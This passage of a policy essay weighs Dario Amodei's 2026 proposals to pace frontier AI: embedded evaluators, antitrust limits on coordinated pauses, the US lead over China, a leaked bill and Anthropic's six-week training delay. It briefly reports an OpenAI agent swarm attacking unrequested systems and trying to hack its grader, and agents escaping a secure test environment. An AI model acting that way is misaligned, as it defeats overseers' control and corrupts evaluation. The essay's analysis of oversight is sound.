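3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

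The steps do not have to come strictly in this order. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did, but Amodei wrote that the second step needs the whole industry and the third needs the whole world.

### What changed after 2023

When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, Amodei saw little point in it. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he thought researchers would have learned little from them about the dangers of later models. He compared the idea to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can act coherently and deceive people, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom gives a similar reason for pausing late instead of early.

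Two developments in 2026 made the matter urgent for Amodei. By his account, AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because developers were using it to build its successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second development was the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the grader that scored their work. Nobody was hurt, but he worried that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

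In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories asked only for the means to slow down if it became necessary, although ABC7 Los Angeles headlined its report *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

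The letter is useful evidence for the realist because the people under competitive pressure describe it themselves. They wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. Leo Gao of OpenAI added that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally, which supports the claim that developers will not wait but is little evidence of whether they could. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the letter helps to establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. This has some value in an assurance game, where a developer would wait if its rivals did, because the developer now knows that senior people at those rivals are looking for a way to wait.

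Anthropic had come close to a conditional commitment in June. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an Anthropic Institute essay that said the company would be expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if its closest rivals verifiably did the same. This was an expectation rather than a promise, and nobody yet had a way to verify a pause.

### Evaluators with an employee's access

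Simmons's three tests require a transitional step to be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to be effective. Embedded evaluators easily pass the first, since they intrude mainly on a company that has agreed to let them in. They also seem to pass the second, since Anthropic had begun working with them by November. In a post on the day the essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the commitment "a great idea" and wrote that OpenAI would do the same (quoted in Reece 2026, *Pacing the frontier*).

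Effectiveness is less certain. Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) doubts the comparison, pointing out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that those supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them.

Karpf is right if the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where a company that learns its rival is waiting has even more reason to train. In an assurance game, information can be enough to make a company wait, without penalties. Suppose developer A does better by waiting if the chance that B is waiting is at least 50%, but A puts that chance at 40%. Evaluators inside B, who would notice a secret training run 80% of the time, then report that they have found none. This raises A's estimate to 77%, so A should now wait.

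This works only if the evaluators are free to report what they find. If B can veto their reports, A learns nothing from their silence. Anthropic had such a veto over METR's October review. The step doesn't slow anyone down by itself, but it is likely to be effective preparation for an agreement on pace if the evaluators can report to rivals as well as to their host.

### An agreement that antitrust law may forbid

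Six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, mostly on 12 September, when Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals within hours. They say slower progress makes a subscription worth less, and they cite the employees' letter as a sign that the coordination began months earlier.

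The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself, and that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object only when companies privately agree to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability." If they are right, the law lets a developer slow down alone, which the realist calls pointless, but forbids it to agree with competitors to slow down together, which might work.

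Felstead had explained the antitrust danger three months earlier. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn some kinds whatever the justification, including agreements among competitors to limit output. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

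The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange a pause. Felstead discusses a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the others stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once they meet agreed safety thresholds. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little risk. If the companies sign a contract with one another, the risk is high. It is lower, but still real, if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Commitment, notice, verification and consequences for cheating would make a pause more likely to hold, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

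Safety may be a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks that fall mainly on people outside the market. But even if a company's lawyers expect to win, they must still consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages. Felstead's earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), argued that such fears may deter companies from joint safety work that would clearly do good.

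Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework but saw no need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, had said there was "no world" in which he would agree to give such powerful companies an exemption. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a conspiracy, but he had signed the Accord by the end of the month. The subtitle of Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calls the request for an exemption "a ruse".

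The charge of disguised self-interest has some basis in Amodei's essay. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That would solve the realist's problem, since no company would lose ground by being careful, but a cartel offers its members the same protection. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreement that slowed everyone equally would preserve Anthropic's lead.

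So coordination among companies does not clearly pass the test of permissibility. Subscribers who wait a few more months for a better chatbot suffer no serious harm, but the public has a legitimate interest in who sets the pace and on what terms. A private agreement also isn't politically possible while the legal risk remains. A statute would help with both problems. Felstead calls it the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a binding legal limit are not conspiring, and legislators would answer to voters for where they set the limit. In June, Felstead saw no sign that such a law was near.

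### How much time a lead can buy

How well a slowdown confined to democracies works depends on China. In November Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Suppose the lead is nine months, and American companies go at half speed while Chinese ones continue as before. The Chinese companies catch up after 18 months, in which the American ones have made nine months' worth of progress, so the slowdown has gained nine extra months. A sharper slowdown would use up the lead sooner and a gentler one later, but either would gain the same nine months.

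Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, so by his own figures the second step is unlikely to be enough. His plan also keeps American controls on chip exports. If these controls held Chinese companies to three-quarters of their normal speed, the lead in the example would last 36 months and provide 18 extra months. A slowdown would also gain more time if Chinese companies depend on copying American models, because they would have less to copy.

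The export controls make the third step harder. China would have to accept limits on its models while the United States continued to deny it chips, which recalls the order of steps in Baruch's plan. An agreement that protected both populations from a catastrophe would be permissible, but Chinese officials could reasonably ask why it should require them to accept second place. Politically, the two governments have got as far as a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote. A binding agreement would be the most effective of the three steps if each side could verify the other's compliance. Embedded evaluators are unlikely to make that possible, since China would probably be as wary of American evaluators in its laboratories as Stalin was of foreign inspectors.

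The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks Amodei has underrated the third step. Its response, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead would allow. The group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and even then it would go as slowly as it could without losing.

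Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he values its benefits, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't. The disagreement is therefore largely about how hard alignment is. If one or two years of work will solve it, a long pause would needlessly delay help for people who are already sick. But if it will take ten years, a slowdown that lasts only as long as the American lead will end before alignment is solved.

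Lifland's plan would probably do more than Amodei's if governments adopted it, but it is less politically feasible because the president has rejected much weaker measures. It also risks part of the lead, since a country nine months ahead would be only five months ahead if the talks took four months and failed. The country would still learn something from failed talks, because nobody can be sure that China would refuse a deal that the United States has never seriously offered.

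### A leaked bill and five principles

Amodei was already asking for legislation before the September essay. In June he argued that the government should be able to stop dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). His essay that month came with a legislative proposal from Anthropic on testing frontier models.

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that safety advocates considered Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress. They could point to its high threshold for blocking a model, its unlicensed evaluators and its override of some state laws. Anthropic replied that it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

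On 30 November Amodei published his sequel, with an outline of a federal law based on five principles:

1. Risk assessment: a developer assesses the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing: government agencies, or organizations they license, test frontier models, and developers can't opt out.
3. Embedded evaluators: every frontier developer has to admit them.
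4. A speed limit: for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a developer can't use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones.
5. Pacing: the law blocks the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

On all three disputed points, the essay asks for more than the draft bill did.

| | Draft bill, October | Amodei's essay, November |
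|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | Need no licence | Government agencies, or organizations they license |
| Blocking a model | Only if the government shows a court that a catastrophe is imminent | If the risk to the public is unacceptable, through a defined administrative process |
| State laws | Overrides some | States may go further in most areas |

The blocking power proposed in the essay would also cover training and internal use, which matters because a model can be dangerous before any customer sees it. Amodei also wrote that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. Mowshowitz (2026) is mostly critical in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but he strongly agrees with Amodei on liability and on leaving the states free to act.

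Amodei may have changed his mind after the criticism, or he may have found it easier to be bold in an essay. A draft bill is better evidence of what a company would accept, because Congress could pass it as written. Anthropic could argue that the October draft has a better chance of success, as Gilabert's strikers could argue for their smaller demand. But that defence is weak if a stronger bill was already under discussion, since the October draft might draw votes away from it. The next draft Anthropic circulates will be more informative than the essay or the October draft.

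Lifland supports the rules on risk assessment, testing and evaluators. The AI Futures Project also wants the government to be able to block models, although it expects bitter disputes over these decisions while the science of risk assessment remains poor. It disagrees with the last principle. It would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than wait for a model to cross a threshold and then argue over whether its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's own difficulty in telling whether its models had crossed a threshold supports that preference, since computing power is easier to measure.

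### What a six-week delay achieves

Amodei announced several measures that Anthropic was taking without waiting for a law. It had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the decision, and Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving capabilities. It had paused the general release of new advanced models until its safety and security measures caught up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

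Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months ahead of one another. The AI Futures Project estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group uses a computer model of AI progress to project how far a measure delays milestones such as an AI that matches the best human researchers and so fully automates AI research, and a later AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The projections vary widely, and the group reports the middle value.

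| Measure | Condition | Median postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Other research continues | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic keeps it up while AI progress accelerates | Automated AI research: about 2 weeks; nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement | Automated AI research: about 2 months; nearly all white-collar work: about 3.5–5 months |

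On these figures, every two or three weeks of delay in pretraining postpones danger by about a day. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can keep researching better training methods during the delay and apply them when the run starts. The 14-day wait postpones danger by more because it applies to every new model and keeps the best one out of the research that produces the next. Lifland thinks the estimated effect of the training delay is slightly too low, but even twice that estimate would be less than a week.

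Amodei is considering how much ground Anthropic might lose to its rivals, while Lifland estimates how much time the world gains, but the two are connected. If six weeks without pretraining set back Anthropic's own progress by only a few days, Anthropic sacrificed less than Amodei suggests, though it may still lose customers by releasing its next model later. Lifland's estimate also leaves out what Anthropic does with the six weeks. If Anthropic uses them to make the model's weights much harder to steal, the delay may be worthwhile even if it doesn't postpone dangerous capabilities at all.

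Investors did not seem alarmed. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, so this doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that investors instantly punish any developer that waits. Anthropic had also raised $81 billion in its stock market listing 11 days earlier. Together, the cash and the rise in its shares make it implausible that Anthropic cannot delay for a few weeks or months.

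OpenAI had also shown that it could hold back. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that, the week before Amodei's first essay, OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards, and Altman told employees that the company was considering slowing development. On 26 September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. OpenAI paused in response to an incident, whereas the training standard requires a developer to wait for adequate safeguards before anything goes wrong.

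### Does a careful leader pull its rivals upward?

Amodei calls his general answer to the realist the "race to the top". By this he means showing that responsible practices are possible and letting competition spread them, rather than building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. Anthropic publishes its safety methods so that other companies can adopt them. Its practices attract talented people, whom rivals try to win back by behaving similarly. Its public analyses of risk help outsiders oversee the whole industry. If this works, competition for staff and customers rewards restraint, and premise 3 of the realist's argument is false even without a common authority.

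Amodei's evidence comes from hiring. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. He asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. After a few do, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in it.

This recollection comes from someone with a stake in the answer, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies. Mowshowitz likes the effect but worries that it can mislead. Candidates for jobs at Anthropic have to show that they fit its culture, so they may praise a practice that mattered little to them and lead rivals to overrate its importance to recruits. Stronger evidence is public. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic in adopting safety policies, and Altman matched the promise of embedded evaluators within a day. But these steps required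 little sacrifice, and the companies later gave themselves exceptions in case rivals are careless. The race to the top has worked best for practices that a company can adopt without falling behind.

A more serious objection is that a leading company speeds up the whole field. Amodei concedes this, writing that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead because it has more influence on the others, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic pushes its rivals to race towards both superintelligence and better safety practices. He considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even the best current practices are woefully inadequate.

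Whether Anthropic does more good than harm depends on how much its example reduces the risk of catastrophe and how much its competition adds to it, and nobody has measured either. Suppose the risk would be 10% without Anthropic, and its example leads rivals to adopt safeguards that cut this to 8%. Suppose also that competition from Anthropic brings dangerous models forward, and that each month of lost safety research adds half a percentage point to the risk. The company then does more good than harm if it has sped up the field by less than four months. If it has sped up the field by six months, the risk is 11%, which is higher than it would be without the company.

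METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so the leader itself has sped up. The finding doesn't show how much this sped up other developers, and METR's researchers attribute much of the change to help from AI, which rivals can use too. Still, a company that doubles its own speed in a year needs good evidence about its influence on others before it can claim to have reduced the total risk.

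Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, reads the September essay as self-deception, in which people sincerely profess a group ideal while they go on competing. This is close to Carr's view of how interest shapes morality, and both are hard to test by examining anyone's sincerity. Anthropic's behaviour is a better test. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission, and the November delay is a small example.

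The plan is also in tension with the theory behind it, because if leading companies have the most influence, a developer that slows down alone gives up some of the influence that was supposed to make others follow. Amodei replies in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front. Mowshowitz counters that if a company can set a good example from second place, it has less reason to fight for first. Anthropic could then accept a delay longer than six weeks, and would learn more about its influence by seeing whether any rival postponed a training run in response.
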